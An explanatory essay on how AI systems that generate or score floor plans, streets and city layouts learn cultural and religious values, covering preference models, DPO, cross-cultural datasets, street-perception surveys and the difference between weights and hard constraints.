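# Whose Cultural Values an AI That Designs Buildings and Cities Should Learn, and How to Keep It Current as They Change

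## What a design system learns when it learns values

Researchers and software companies now build design systems, meaning any artificial intelligence (AI) systems that evaluate, generate or choose among designs for buildings, streets or neighbourhoods. Some design requirements are geometric. For example, rooms must not overlap, and a corridor has to reach every flat. The rest depend on what people consider good, so developers use human judgement for those. They show people two pictures and ask which is better, pay architects to mark drawings, or train a model on thousands of existing homes.

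But people's judgements of homes and streets differ between places, populations and religions, and they change over time, while a building may stand for a century. So whoever builds a design system has to decide whose judgement it should learn and how long to rely on that judgement. Both decisions depend on what the system learns from people.

### Four kinds of design system

Some systems score photographs of streets. Place Pulse, a project of the MIT Media Lab, showed internet users two Google Street View images and asked which street looked safer. Its second edition, described by Quintana, Gu and colleagues in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (2025), had over 110,000 images from 56 cities, which people from 162 countries compared for safety, liveliness, wealth, beauty, boredom and gloom. A model trained on these votes can score streets nobody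 voted on. *Cross-View Urban Sensing* (2026) maps predicted safety road by road across Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Manila, including roads with no photograph in the sample. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses such scores to plan walking routes.

Other systems draw floor plans. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) built one, *FLOORA*, at the design-software company Autodesk. It fills the outline of an apartment building with flats, corridors and cores (the shafts that hold stairs and lifts).

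*Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Wang and Sun, 2026) presents a system that plans land use across a city district. It leaves the homes where they are and gives every other plot one of eight uses, such as park, school or office. The researchers defined success themselves, as the sum of five equally weighted scores for service, ecology, economy, equity and satisfaction. The service score, for instance, counts how many kinds of amenity lie within 500 metres of each residential area. The satisfaction score comes from a language model that plays residents, developers and government officials.

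Finally, image generators can depict public spaces that do not exist yet. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) adjusted an image generator using the choices of people from Montréal community organisations, so that its images of squares and promenades would come closer to what those people wanted.

### A cheap flat with an open kitchen

A family may move into a flat with an open kitchen because the flat is cheap. A design system that records only this choice doesn't learn whether the family wanted an open kitchen.

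The system has recorded a preference, a choice of one option over another on a given occasion. The family chose this flat over the others at that month's prices. A value is a lasting standard by which people judge things good or bad, and the family's values may conflict with the flat's layout. Perhaps they think guests should not see the cooking, and would put up a wall if they could afford one. The choice may instead reflect values unrelated to kitchens, such as thrift or the importance of saving for a child's education.

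Custom is what people in a place usually do or build, whether or not anyone would defend it. If every developer in the district leaves out the kitchen wall to save money, open kitchens are the custom there, and the family could only choose among homes that had them. Perception is how a place looks or feels to somebody. The family may have thought the kitchen looked bright and roomy in the advertisement and still disliked open kitchens.

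A system that records only the purchase will score open kitchens above closed ones. If developers then build what scores well, the next family has even fewer closed kitchens to choose from, and its purchase seems to confirm the score.

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found that AI researchers often use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They propose that values are the most general of the three, that people form goals from their values in a particular situation, and that preferences rank the options in light of both. Inferring values from preferences is harder than working out preferences from values, because many different values can produce the same choice. McKinlay and colleagues cite work by Liscio and colleagues which also concludes that behaviour alone may not reveal enough about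 values.

The obvious remedy is to ask people for their reasons. The same review reports an experiment from outside architecture in which Siebert and colleagues used people's choices and stated motives to estimate how they rank their values. This worked only slightly better than using the stated motives alone, so the motives seem to carry most of the information. Asking doesn't fully solve the problem, because people find it hard to state their values without concrete examples, and the motives they report may differ from their actual ones.

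The four terms help show how much the inputs to the systems above differ. Place Pulse votes record perceptions. *Do Streetscapes Still Matter for Customer Ratings of Eating and Drinking Establishments* (2025), which uses a model built on those votes, treats the scores as approximations of perception, not objective measures. A street can look safe and have a lot of crime, and people who think it looks safe may still be happy to trade some safety for a livelier evening. FLOORA's data lean towards custom, because the researchers told their architects to judge by conventions common in North America, so even an architect who disliked those conventions was supposed to apply them. Intelli-Planner starts from goals that its developers wrote down. The Montréal project comes closest to values, since participants named what mattered to them in a public space before comparing pictures, though each comparison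 is still a preference between two images.

### From comparisons to a finished plan

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings, words or works, so that a system can act on it. FLOORA is a good example because its developers describe every stage.

A design system starts learning values before anyone judges its designs. *Computer-Aided Layout Generation for Building Design* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains that generative models learn the distribution of their training examples, which means roughly that they produce more of what they have seen. FLOORA's base model was trained on 4.1 million synthetic layouts, most of them derived from an earlier design program, and the patterns it learned fitted real buildings badly. Its first attempt passed all the automatic checks 90.2% of the time on new synthetic outlines, but only 23.8% of the time on the footprints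 of real North American apartment buildings.

Ten architects then evaluated generated plans. For each outline, an architect saw four plans, rated each from 1 to 5, ranked them with ties allowed, and redrew the best one. A ranking of four plans without ties contains six pairwise comparisons, or judgements of which of two plans is better. The researchers dropped pairs in which an architect's ranking contradicted that architect's ratings, which left about 90,000 comparisons.

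The instructions tied ratings to repair time. A plan earned a 4 if an architect could fix its flaws in about a minute, and a 1 if that would take more than five. The instructions also called for corridors one to two metres wide and studio or one-bedroom flats of 30 to 60 square metres, and they put correctness before creativity. These criteria suit a drafting tool, but the score measures how soon an architect could finish the drawing, which is different from how well a family would live in the flat.

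The comparisons next train a preference model, a second network that predicts which of two plans people would prefer. It gives each plan a single number, its score s, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB)))

If plan A scores 1.1 points higher than plan B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 75% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(-1.1)) is about 0.75. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%.

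The scores start out as guesses, and training corrects them by adjusting the network to make the total penalty across all pairs as small as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the architect's choice. With a gap of 1.1, the penalty is 0.29 if the architect chose A and 1.39 if the architect chose B. The network computes each score from the plan itself, so after training it can score plans that no architect has seen.

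The formula has two properties that cause trouble later. First, it uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a preference model can rank four dismal plans without indicating that all four are dismal. The architects' 1-to-5 ratings contained that information, but FLOORA's developers used them only to filter out inconsistent pairs. Second, a result of 75% for A is ambiguous. It could describe a group in which everyone picks A three times out of four, or one in which three quarters always pick A and one quarter never does. In a building, that last quarter may be the people who cannot live with A at all.

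The last stage is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, in this case on human judgements of its outputs. FLOORA first learned to imitate about 10,000 of the plans that the architects had redrawn. It then drew eight plans for a given outline, each plan received a reward, and training made the better-rewarded plans more likely. The reward combined the preference model's score with automatic checks that the flats fit inside the outline without overlapping, that each floor has between one and four cores, and that at least 95% of the flats measure 30 square metres or more. The last check depends on someone's decision about how small a home may be.

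Human judges picked FLOORA's plan as the best in 89.3% of evaluations against several general-purpose AI models. It is less clear how much the learned preferences contributed to this. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues also trained versions on the automatic checks alone and had another AI model compare the results. The version without learned preferences did better in the smallest model tested this way, but the preference-trained version won by a growing margin in larger models. The architects' judgements therefore seem to add something that the rules miss, provided the model is big enough. The AI judge had matched the architects' own choices in 77.5% of 10,000 pairs, which is decent but leaves some doubt about narrow wins.

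A design system can be trained without human judges. *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a generator whose rewards depend only on things such as whether the rooms connect as requested and have the right areas. But the generator also learns from example plans, all of single-floor homes from Asia, and so picks up whatever assumptions about how people should live shaped those homes.

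Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the generator directly on the human comparisons, without a separate preference model. Each comparison makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. An output's implied score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability in a frozen copy of the generator from before fine-tuning, where β is a constant that the developer sets. These scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula as before. If β is 1 and the generator has become three times as likely to produce A but just as likely as before to produce B, the score gap is log 3, or about 1.1, and the formula again gives a 75% probability that A is preferred. Mushkani and colleagues used DPO in Montréal. Their participants answered on a sliding scale with a neutral midpoint, but DPO requires a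 winner and a loser, so the researchers reduced the answers to a single label by majority vote.

### Why buildings are a special case

Most of these methods come from chatbots, where a badly learned value does limited damage because a person who dislikes a reply can ask for another. In a building, the same mistake lasts for decades. The client and the architect choose the design, but most of the people who live with it are later tenants, neighbours and passers-by who had no part in the choice.

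A site can also hold only one design. A music service can play different songs to two listeners who disagree, but a courtyard can't be both open and closed to the street. A building can still accommodate some differences, since it can mix open and closed kitchens, and a later owner can knock down a wall. The conflict is sharpest over the shared and fixed parts, such as stairs, corridors and the division of a floor into flats, which are the parts that FLOORA draws.

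Feedback is also slower for buildings than for chatbots, whose developers can watch people use the product the day they release it. A family learns that its bedroom backs onto the lift after moving in, which may be years after someone approved the plan. FLOORA's developers collected judgements in several rounds and improved the model between rounds. This was quick and sensible, but everyone involved was judging drawings.

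Even the experience that does accumulate is hard to gather. Christoforetti (2025) points out in *Resistant Data* that architecture is site-specific and does not repeat, that much of its knowledge sits in coded drawings, and that no professional or public body is set up to collect them. She sees an advantage in this "productive slowness", which gives designers time to consider what they want to automate. They may need that time, because she argues that technology tends to amplify the values a society has inherited. A widely used design system could put an odd idea about corridors into thousands of buildings before any tenants have complained, whereas a single architect with the same idea would affect only a few.

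### What people value and whose values should count

McKinlay and colleagues separate the technical problem of getting a system to follow certain values from the normative problem of deciding which values it should follow. The technical problem includes the factual question of what particular people value. No amount of data on that question would settle the normative problem, because whose values should guide the design is a moral question.

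In a block of a hundred households around a courtyard, an error-free survey might find that 60 want a gate to keep outsiders out and 40 want the courtyard open to the neighbourhood's children. Concluding that the gate should be built requires a premise the survey does not contain, for example that a majority of the current residents should decide. Other premises fit the same numbers just as well, such as that children with nowhere else to play have the stronger claim, or that the households living there in thirty years count too.

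Surveying people about the premises as well would leave the same gap, because the result would be one more fact about what people think. If 70 of the hundred households favoured majority rule, someone would still have to explain why the opinion of those hundred households should bind the children outside the gate. The point goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step.

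Unanimous agreement among residents does not always settle what should be built. If all hundred households want the gate, there is often nothing left to argue about in practice. But suppose all hundred prefer a front entrance with steps, and nobody in them currently uses a wheelchair. Their agreement leaves open whether the next tenant, who might use one, should have a step-free entrance.

Some philosophers reply that moral truths are truths about what people would value after enough reflection, so facts do answer the moral question. But these would have to be facts about ideal reflection, which ranking floor plans by repair time does not supply. The theory also needs an argument, which a larger survey would not provide.

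Developers choose whose values a design system learns, usually without saying so. FLOORA learned from ten architects and the conventions of one continent. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues found that additional feedback helped a good deal at first and less later, and they suggest that such a curve can be used to judge when more annotation is no longer worth the effort. This helps developers decide how much feedback to collect from architects, but not whether they should also ask tenants.

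Intelli-Planner rated layouts using five equally weighted scores. Its own layouts beat the existing neighbourhoods by 45% in Beijing, 32% in Chicago and 27% in Madrid, but layouts that assigned uses to plots at random also beat them in all three cities. Yong and colleagues suggest that plans from decades ago may not match current goals. That may be part of the explanation, but the system's developers chose those goals. The likelier explanation is that the scores leave out much of what people in those neighbourhoods were trying to achieve.

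## How far judgements and house plans differ between places and populations

The more people differ in how they judge homes and streets, the more it matters whose judgement a design system learns. If everyone judged alike, ten North American architects could speak for tenants in Lagos. The evidence on how much people differ is patchy. This section starts with existing buildings, because generators learn from them first.

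### Naming the rooms in someone else's home

Abouagour and Garyfallidis (2025), in *ResPlan*, collected 17,000 floor plans from property listings in South Asia and tested whether a model trained on one region's homes can interpret another's. They compared these plans with two older datasets, RPLAN and Modified Swiss Dwellings. RPLAN, the most widely used floor-plan dataset, contains about 80,000 homes from the Chinese property market, so much of the research on floor-plan generators starts from fairly simple Chinese flats. Modified Swiss Dwellings supplied another 18,000 homes.

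The model had to label each room in a plan as a bedroom, bathroom, kitchen, living room or balcony. It received the plan as a network in which each room was a point and lines joined neighbouring rooms. The only data on each room were eight numbers, such as its area, its position in the plan, the number of adjoining rooms and their sizes. The table shows the share of rooms the model labelled correctly.

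| Trained on | South Asian homes | Chinese homes | Swiss homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian homes | 92.6% | 64.9% | 32.2% |
| Chinese homes | 58.2% | 90.7% | not reported |
| Swiss homes | 19.0% | not reported | 81.8% |

On South Asian homes, the Swiss-trained model did worse than a second model, which Abouagour and Garyfallidis trained without any information about individual rooms. The second model named 34% of the rooms correctly, apparently by giving every room the same name.

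Part of the explanation is that the homes differ. The South Asian plans average 8.1 rooms against 6.7 in the Chinese ones, and they have a larger share of bathrooms. Swiss flats tend to connect their rooms through a corridor. Chinese plans also did little to help a model name the rooms in South Asian ones. Training first on 75,000 Chinese plans raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points when the model was then trained on 1% of the South Asian training plans, and by nothing when it was trained on 5%, which is about 690 plans.

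The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because differences in the data could make a model fail abroad even if the flats in both countries were identical. The model can name 87.2% of South Asian rooms from area alone, so errors in measuring area will affect its answers, and RPLAN's plans are small images with no scale in metres. The Swiss data counts two rooms as neighbours if their outlines touch, while ResPlan also links rooms through doors and windows. Abouagour and Garyfallidis also had to sort Chinese and Swiss room types into the same five categories, and some types may not have fit neatly.

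The results also depend on which region's plans the model is trained on. A model trained on South Asian plans correctly names 32.2% of Swiss rooms, while one trained on Swiss plans correctly names 19.0% of South Asian rooms. These figures therefore don't measure the distance between the two cultures, which would be the same in both directions.

Even a perfect measurement of layouts would show only how homes are customarily built. Swiss homes may have corridors because residents want to reach the bathroom without crossing the living room, or just because of fire regulations or developers' habits.

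The collections may also misrepresent local custom. ResPlan's plans come from property websites, so they show what sellers advertise. Automatic checks then removed 37% of the raw plans, including those with ambiguous labels or disconnected interiors. Many of these were presumably bad drawings, but the checks could also exclude a house whose rooms open onto a courtyard instead of onto each other.

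### The living room in 15 countries

Homes look much more alike across borders when researchers measure how people can move through them. Space syntax, an architectural theory set out by Bill Hillier and Julienne Hanson in 1984, treats a building as a network of spaces and scores each space by how easily people can get from it to all the others. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax*, wrote software that recovers this network from plans in many formats. The software cuts rooms into simple shapes, so an L-shaped living room becomes at least two spaces, and then averages the scores of the pieces.

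To compare countries, they scored each space by adding up 1 divided by the number of steps to every other space. A space next door adds 1, and a space two steps away adds 1/2. Take a small flat in which the living room opens directly onto a bedroom, a bathroom and a balcony:

- The living room scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
- Each of the other rooms scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.
- The average is 2.25, so the living room stands at 1.33 times the average and the others at 0.89.

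If a corridor linked all four rooms instead, the living room would score exactly the same as the bedroom.

Jiang and colleagues applied this to RPLAN, the Swiss flats, a Japanese collection and a set of homes from 13 countries, which together cover 15 countries. In all four collections, shared rooms such as living rooms had the highest typical score, at 1.15 to 1.25 times the average for the home. The next most accessible kind of room scored 0.13 to 0.30 lower. So the Swiss flats in which the model trained on South Asian homes misnamed two rooms out of three still share this pattern with Chinese and Japanese ones.

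This similarity is real, but it is weak evidence of a shared value. Hardly anyone builds a home in which people walk through the bathroom to reach the bedroom, so few other rooms could take the living room's place. The analysis also puts all shared rooms into one class, even though a family that keeps a reception room for guests apart from its own sitting room, as some do for religious reasons, uses the two for nearly opposite purposes.

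Jiang and colleagues then turned the pattern into a goal for training generators. The living room was the most accessible room in every collection, but its lead varied, so they chose 20,348 Chinese homes with eight rooms as a reference. With a somewhat different formula for accessibility, shared rooms in these homes had a typical lead of 0.63. In plans from HouseDiffusion, a generator trained on RPLAN, the typical lead was only 0.34. A generator can evidently train on thousands of homes from one country and still reproduce that country's custom only weakly.

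The reward for a generated plan was:

reward = 8 × (L − N) − λ × E

L is the accessibility of the most accessible living room, and N is that of the most accessible room of any other kind. E measures how far the plan's total area exceeds a set limit, and λ sets how much that excess counts. Jiang and colleagues added the area term because generators could otherwise raise their reward by expanding the plan. Training on this reward brought the output of five generators closer to the Chinese reference. In the main results, the gap from that reference shrank by 27.0% for the typical accessibility of the different kinds of room and by 32.2% for the distribution of the living room's lead in accessibility.

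The reward increases with the living room's lead in accessibility over other rooms, and the Chinese homes are used only to judge the results. This works well while generated plans fall short of real Chinese ones, but the reward has no upper limit on how central the living room can be. Some families want a corridor that serves every room, yet a flat with one would get a negative reward if the software counted the corridor as a room, because the corridor would be more accessible than the living room. Jiang and colleagues recommend choosing reference homes that match the place, and a developer who works outside China should probably reconsider the reward as well.

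### A thousand people and 400 streets

Quintana and colleagues ran a survey to find out how people judge places, which floor plans don't record. The survey, called SPECS (Street Perception Evaluation Considering Socioeconomics), recruited 200 people from each of five places: Santiago in Chile, the Amsterdam area, Nigeria, Singapore, and San Francisco and Santa Clara in California. The photographs they judged came from Santiago, Amsterdam, Abuja, Singapore and San Francisco, with 80 from each city.

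Each participant judged five pairs of photographs on each of ten questions. Six of the questions came from Place Pulse, and the other four were about which place looked greener, better to walk in, better to cycle in and better to live near. Participants could also answer that both places looked the same. Each photograph received a score from 0 to 10, which rises with the share of comparisons it won and accounts for the strength of the photographs it was compared with.

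Men and women judged safety differently when the researchers pooled all five countries. In the United States, judgements of safety differed between people with low incomes and those with middle and high incomes, and between people with bachelor's degrees and those with postgraduate degrees. Young and older Dutch participants differed on which streets look good for cycling. In Chile and Singapore, no demographic groups differed significantly on any judgement. There were about as many differences between personality groups as between demographic groups, and most of the personality differences were between people who scored high and low on extraversion or conscientiousness.

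These findings need some caution because Quintana and colleagues made so many comparisons. Five demographic characteristics, ten questions and six sets of participants (each country, plus everyone together) allow up to 300 tests. They counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. In 300 tests, chance would produce about 15 such differences, and they found eight. Some groups were too small to test, so the true number of tests is lower, but any single result could easily be a fluke.

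The results on safety are more believable, since four of the eight differences concern that one question, and earlier research also found that women tend to see streets as less safe. It's less clear what people disagreed about, because the survey didn't define "safe". One participant may have thought about muggers and another about cars.

Median scores barely differed between countries, but this is weak evidence of agreement because it largely follows from how the scores work. Each country's scores come from its own participants' comparisons of the same 400 photographs, and whenever one photograph wins, another loses. If the Nigerian participants had ranked the streets in exactly the opposite order to the Dutch, the two groups' median scores would still be about the same. Quintana and colleagues note that the scores are valid only within the pool of ratings that produced them. Checking whether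 the same streets rank highest in each country would be a much better test of agreement.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups, because each group's scores also come from its own ratings. A group's average might shift just because its members more often answered that both streets looked the same.

A later analysis of the same survey gives a stronger reason to think that place matters. *It is not always greener on the other side* (Quintana, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined only the question about greenery. It compared people's scores with the share of each photograph that plants fill, and trained a model to predict the scores from seven features. The most important were where the participants lived and where the photograph came from. Demographics and personality played no significant role. People's home city therefore affects how much greenery they see, even though greenery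 is one of the most visible qualities a place can have.

One explanation is that people judge a street against the streets they know. Singaporeans rated their city as slightly less green than the other cities, although it is well planted. Participants from Santiago found the other cities more beautiful than their own by almost half a standard deviation, the largest such difference in the survey. Participants from the Amsterdam area thought their own city better for walking and cycling, but they may have been right, since Amsterdam came first on every positive question when the researchers combined the answers from all five countries.

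If expectations do work this way, a resident's judgement reflects what they are used to as well as what they think is good. A design system trained on Dutch comparisons might give low ratings to streets without good cycle paths, while one trained elsewhere might not, even if both populations would enjoy cycling equally.

### Why a model trained on older votes scores streets higher

The largest differences in SPECS are between people and a model. Quintana and colleagues took an existing model trained on the votes from Place Pulse 2.0, the project's second edition, and had it score the same 400 photographs. In the published version of their paper, the model's median score was higher than the participants' by 15% for safety, 24% for wealth, 38% for beauty and 71% for liveliness. For boredom it was 32% lower, and for gloom the two almost matched. (The preprint attached some of these percentages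 to the wrong questions.)

Quintana and colleagues conclude that using a single model for all places may distort local results, and they recommend training such models further on local data. The advice is sensible, but the gap has several possible causes, some of which have little to do with local taste.

The scoring method probably explains a large part of the difference between the model's scores and the participants'. The model's developers trained it only on the top 5% and bottom 5% of Place Pulse photographs for each quality. Its score is the probability that a street belongs with the top group, multiplied by 10. A 7 for liveliness therefore means that the model gives the street a 70% chance of belonging with the top group rather than the bottom one. A 7 from the participants means that they judged the street livelier than most of the others it was compared with among these 400. Both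 scores can be correct, but they measure different things, so their medians are not directly comparable.

The choice of photographs could also widen the gap. SPECS drew its images from 2.4 square kilometres of each city, in the centre or, for Abuja, in a well-developed area, and the researchers tried to avoid highways and deserted roads. Place Pulse has about 2,000 photographs per city, so it presumably reaches well beyond the centre. Central streets are livelier than most, so a model trained on the wider range ought to score them high. The SPECS participants compared these streets only with each other, so some had to rank low. This would explain why liveliness shows the largest gap and why the model's scores for boredom are too low.

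Place may matter too. The model rated Abuja's streets 31% more depressing than the participants did, and San Francisco's 37% less. Place Pulse includes no Nigerian city, so the model may have learned what gloomy streets look like in other countries and misapplied it to Abuja. Alternatively, if the participants also found Abuja a little gloomier than San Francisco, a model trained only on the gloomiest and most cheerful streets might have exaggerated the difference.

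The participants also differed. Place Pulse collected votes from any internet users who chose to take part, while SPECS paid its participants and balanced them by age and gender.

Finally, Place Pulse 2.0 came out in 2016, and people's ideas of a lively or beautiful street may have changed since then. Comparing it with SPECS can't show whether they did, because the photographs, participants and scoring also differ. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by showing the old Place Pulse pairs to new participants from similar backgrounds and counting how many judgements reverse. Until then, the 71% gap on liveliness is not evidence that values have changed.

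### What people in Montréal agreed on

SPECS participants clicked on pictures and did not have to explain their choices. For *Street review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) interviewed 28 Montréal residents at length. They recruited participants through community organisations and gave priority to people whom planners often overlook, such as recent immigrants and people with limited mobility.

Different groups of residents looked for different things. Accessibility and safety made up 45.6% of the statements from people with mobility impairments, 37.6% of those from older people and 14.2% of those from young adults. One participant, whose mother uses a wheelchair, said that "even a small flight of stairs means we have to turn around." Young adults talked most about looks and upkeep. LGBTQ participants talked most about whether a place felt welcoming, and mentioned signs in several languages and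 life on the street at night.

Twelve of the 28 then scored photographs of 20 streets from 1 to 4 on accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity (roughly, how welcoming the street is to everyone). People with mobility impairments gave an average inclusivity score of about 1.8, and LGBTQ participants gave about 2.3. But only two people had mobility impairments, and both were also older women, so it is impossible to tell whether their impairments, age or gender explain their low scores.

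Mushkani and Koseki used the scores to train a model that predicts how six groups would rate any street, and ran it on 45,000 photographs of the city. One of the resulting maps, which shows how inclusive Montréal's streets are for people with mobility impairments, rests on the judgement of two people. The model accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for unseen photographs, but that test covered only nine of the 60 viewpoints from which the scored photographs were taken.

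The model also shifted the meaning of inclusivity slightly towards aesthetics. In the participants' scores, inclusivity correlated about equally with accessibility (0.55) and aesthetics (0.54). In the model's predictions for the city, those correlations were 0.51 and 0.64. A model that uses only photographs tends to pick up features that are easy to see in them, and a tidy row of trees is easier to see than a missing ramp.

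*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this project, reports how far the participants agreed. The measure is 1 if everyone gives each street the same score and about 0 if one person's score doesn't help predict another's, and it can be negative. When 17 people ranked seven photographs on twelve criteria, agreement was near zero or negative for "inclusive" and "practical", and higher for some qualities that people can see directly. When the twelve participants scored streets, agreement was higher overall, but it was again higher for aesthetics than for inclusivity.

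Poor photographs caused some of this disagreement. Mushkani checked for blur, bad lighting and hard-to-recognise features, and found that people still disagreed about inclusivity when the pictures were good. He interprets the remaining disagreement as a genuine difference between people. That may be right, but two people who value the same things may also disagree because they have to guess at what a photograph doesn't show, such as who is on the street on a Saturday night, which affects whether it is welcoming.

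The twelve also met in three groups of three to five. Each person scored the photographs alone, then the group discussed them and agreed on a shared score. Agreement was higher between the groups' scores than between individuals' scores on all four criteria, though differences remained, especially on inclusivity. Mushkani takes this as evidence that discussion brings people closer to agreement.

It probably does, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. A group's score pools several opinions, and pooled opinions agree better than single ones even if nobody says a word. A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If agreement between individuals is r, then agreement between the averages of groups of k people is:

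kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3 and k = 4, this gives 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63, so averaging could more than double the agreement without any discussion. Asking people to score the streets again in private after the meeting would show how much of the increase came from persuasion rather than averaging, and whether quieter members had only gone along with the group.

A design system can learn some qualities from a small sample much more safely than others. Twelve people may be enough to show roughly which streets in a city look attractive, but a model of which streets are inclusive could easily change if it were based on a different twelve people.

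### Image generators and regional building

Developers who want people's opinions on places that don't exist yet often need an image generator to show what those places would look like. Image generators, like floor-plan generators, reproduce patterns from their training data.

Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026), in *AI's Blind Spots*, prompted two image generators, FLUX.1 schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for street-view images of every US state, every state capital and "USA". They made 150 images for each prompt and measured how different the sets looked. The images reflected a fair amount of real geography. For example, those of Arizona, Nevada and New Mexico, which are neighbouring desert states, resembled one another.

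Requests for just "USA" mostly produced big-city streets, with very little of this variety. FLUX's images of Hawaii were almost eight times as far from its "USA" images as its images of New Jersey were. Some small state capitals came out wrong even when the request named them. FLUX gave Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European-looking buildings, and Stable Diffusion gave Olympia, the capital of Washington State, something like ancient Greek architecture, presumably because of its name.

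Image generators are also less accurate with less common ways of building. Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture inside the mirage*, had two architectural historians check 600 images that five popular generators made in January 2025, covering 30 architectural styles and elements. On average, 42% of the images were accurate. Common subjects were accurate 2.7 times as often as rare ones. The generators also tended to over-decorate. They got the ornate Corinthian capital (the carved top of a column) right 95% of the time, but the plainer Doric and Ionic capitals only 5% of the time.

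Newer generators may do better. The 30 subjects also come mostly from the Western canon, so the test is only indirect evidence of how well generators draw building traditions from elsewhere. But Doric columns are standard in textbooks on architectural history, and a generator that can't draw one is unlikely to do better with the mud-brick houses of a particular valley in Yemen.

This matters for value learning because residents who compare images can only choose among the designs they are shown. If every image of a town's new square shows the same glass-fronted downtown, a preference model can't learn from those choices that most residents would have liked a shaded arcade like the ones their grandparents built. The data would then suggest that people in this town want much the same thing as people everywhere else.

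More specific requests help. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, asked Stable Diffusion XL for an African house and got four nearly identical pictures. When a language model rewrote the request first, the pictures covered a wider range of African styles. Four pictures per version is a tiny sample, and the language model now chooses the styles and may also overlook some. People who know a town's buildings could write the request themselves.

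## Religious requirements that cannot be traded against other goods

Most of the judgements described so far are matters of degree. One street looks a little safer than another, or a plan needs two more minutes of repair. But some religious households won't live in a flat where neighbours can see into the family rooms, and no amount of sunlight makes up for the lack of privacy. A design system can mishandle such a requirement by treating it as a preference to weigh against others, or by assuming that everyone who shares the religion has the same requirement.

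### How religion reaches a floor plan

*The impact of generative principles on the traditional Islamic built environment* (Alnaim, Albaqawy and colleagues, 2022) traces Saudi Arabia's traditional architecture to three layers of authority. The first is the text of the Qur'an and the recorded sayings of the Prophet Muhammad. The second is scholars' interpretations, which sometimes differ. The third is local custom, which combines people's own readings of the religious sources with the long-standing habits of their region.

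According to one of the Prophet's sayings, people should neither harm others nor return harm. Under this principle, an owner could build as high as he liked, provided he didn't look into his neighbours' homes or cut off their light and air. Ground-floor windows onto the street were rare and required the consent of the neighbours they affected. A house could have two doors, one for guests, which led to a reception room (the majlis), and one for the family, which led to the courtyard.

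Scripture leaves much of the design open. Alnaim and colleagues cite a verse on privacy that forbids believers to enter other people's houses until they are sure of their welcome and have greeted those inside. A separate guest door is one way to honour that verse, but there are others. When the researchers asked Saudi architecture students how a society secures privacy, most described barriers and closed walls. The researchers consider this only partly right, because communities can express the same principle in many physical forms.

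Jewish law has a similar rule. The Mishnah, a rabbinic law code from around the year 200, forbids people who share a courtyard from putting a door opposite a neighbour's door or a window opposite a neighbour's window. Orthodox Jews also avoid operating electrical devices on the Sabbath, so some apartment buildings run a lift that stops at every floor without anyone pressing a button.

Vastu, a Hindu building tradition, assigns rooms to compass directions, usually with the kitchen in the south-east. Some buyers treat these rules as binding and refuse a flat that breaks them, while others just see a good orientation as a bonus.

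### Weights and constraints

A weight sets how much of one good makes up for a loss of another, while a constraint is a condition that a design must meet before its other qualities count.

Suppose a design system rates flats from 0 to 10 on daylight and privacy, and combines the ratings like this:

score = 3 × daylight + 2 × privacy

| | Daylight | Privacy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat X | 9 | 2 | 31 |
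| Flat Y | 5 | 6 | 27 |

The system picks X. If the household requires privacy of at least 4, X is the wrong choice, because the household can't live in it.

Raising the weight on privacy above 3 puts Y ahead of X, but it repairs only that comparison. The household might also have to choose between a flat with daylight 10 and privacy 3 and another with daylight 0 and privacy 4. It can accept only the second, which wins only if the weight on privacy exceeds 30.

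At a weight of 31, the system makes a new mistake: it scores a completely dark flat with privacy 5 above the sunniest possible flat with privacy 4, by 155 points to 154. The household wanted privacy of at least 4, and above that level it would trade some privacy for sun. A single weight can't represent this preference, because it gives each point of privacy the same value above the threshold as below it.

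### Why a finite score cannot represent "never"

A developer could keep the original weights and deduct 1,000 points from any flat with privacy below 4. This ranks flats correctly when their privacy is certain, but it allows the trade-off again when their privacy might change. Suppose a flat has privacy 6 today, with a 0.1% chance that a new building next door will reduce it to 2. The expected deduction is one point, so a third of a point of daylight is enough to offset it.

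A bigger deduction means that more of the other goods are needed to compensate, but it doesn't rule compensation out. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows why. Ranking gambles by the average of a single number requires an assumption called continuity. Under continuity, if someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a bad one, they must find some gamble between the good and the bad exactly as attractive as the middling one. If the bad outcome is so terrible that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative, no such gamble exists, and a single number can't represent the person's preferences. The score then needs two parts. The system first compares the chance of avoiding the terrible outcome, and considers everything else only to break ties.

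Taken literally, a privacy requirement that can't be traded against other goods is stricter than most households would want. Someone might one day be able to see in through almost any window, so a system that put avoiding even the smallest risk of this above everything else would design homes without windows. A family that accepts ordinary windows evidently tolerates some risk, and the designer should ask how much.

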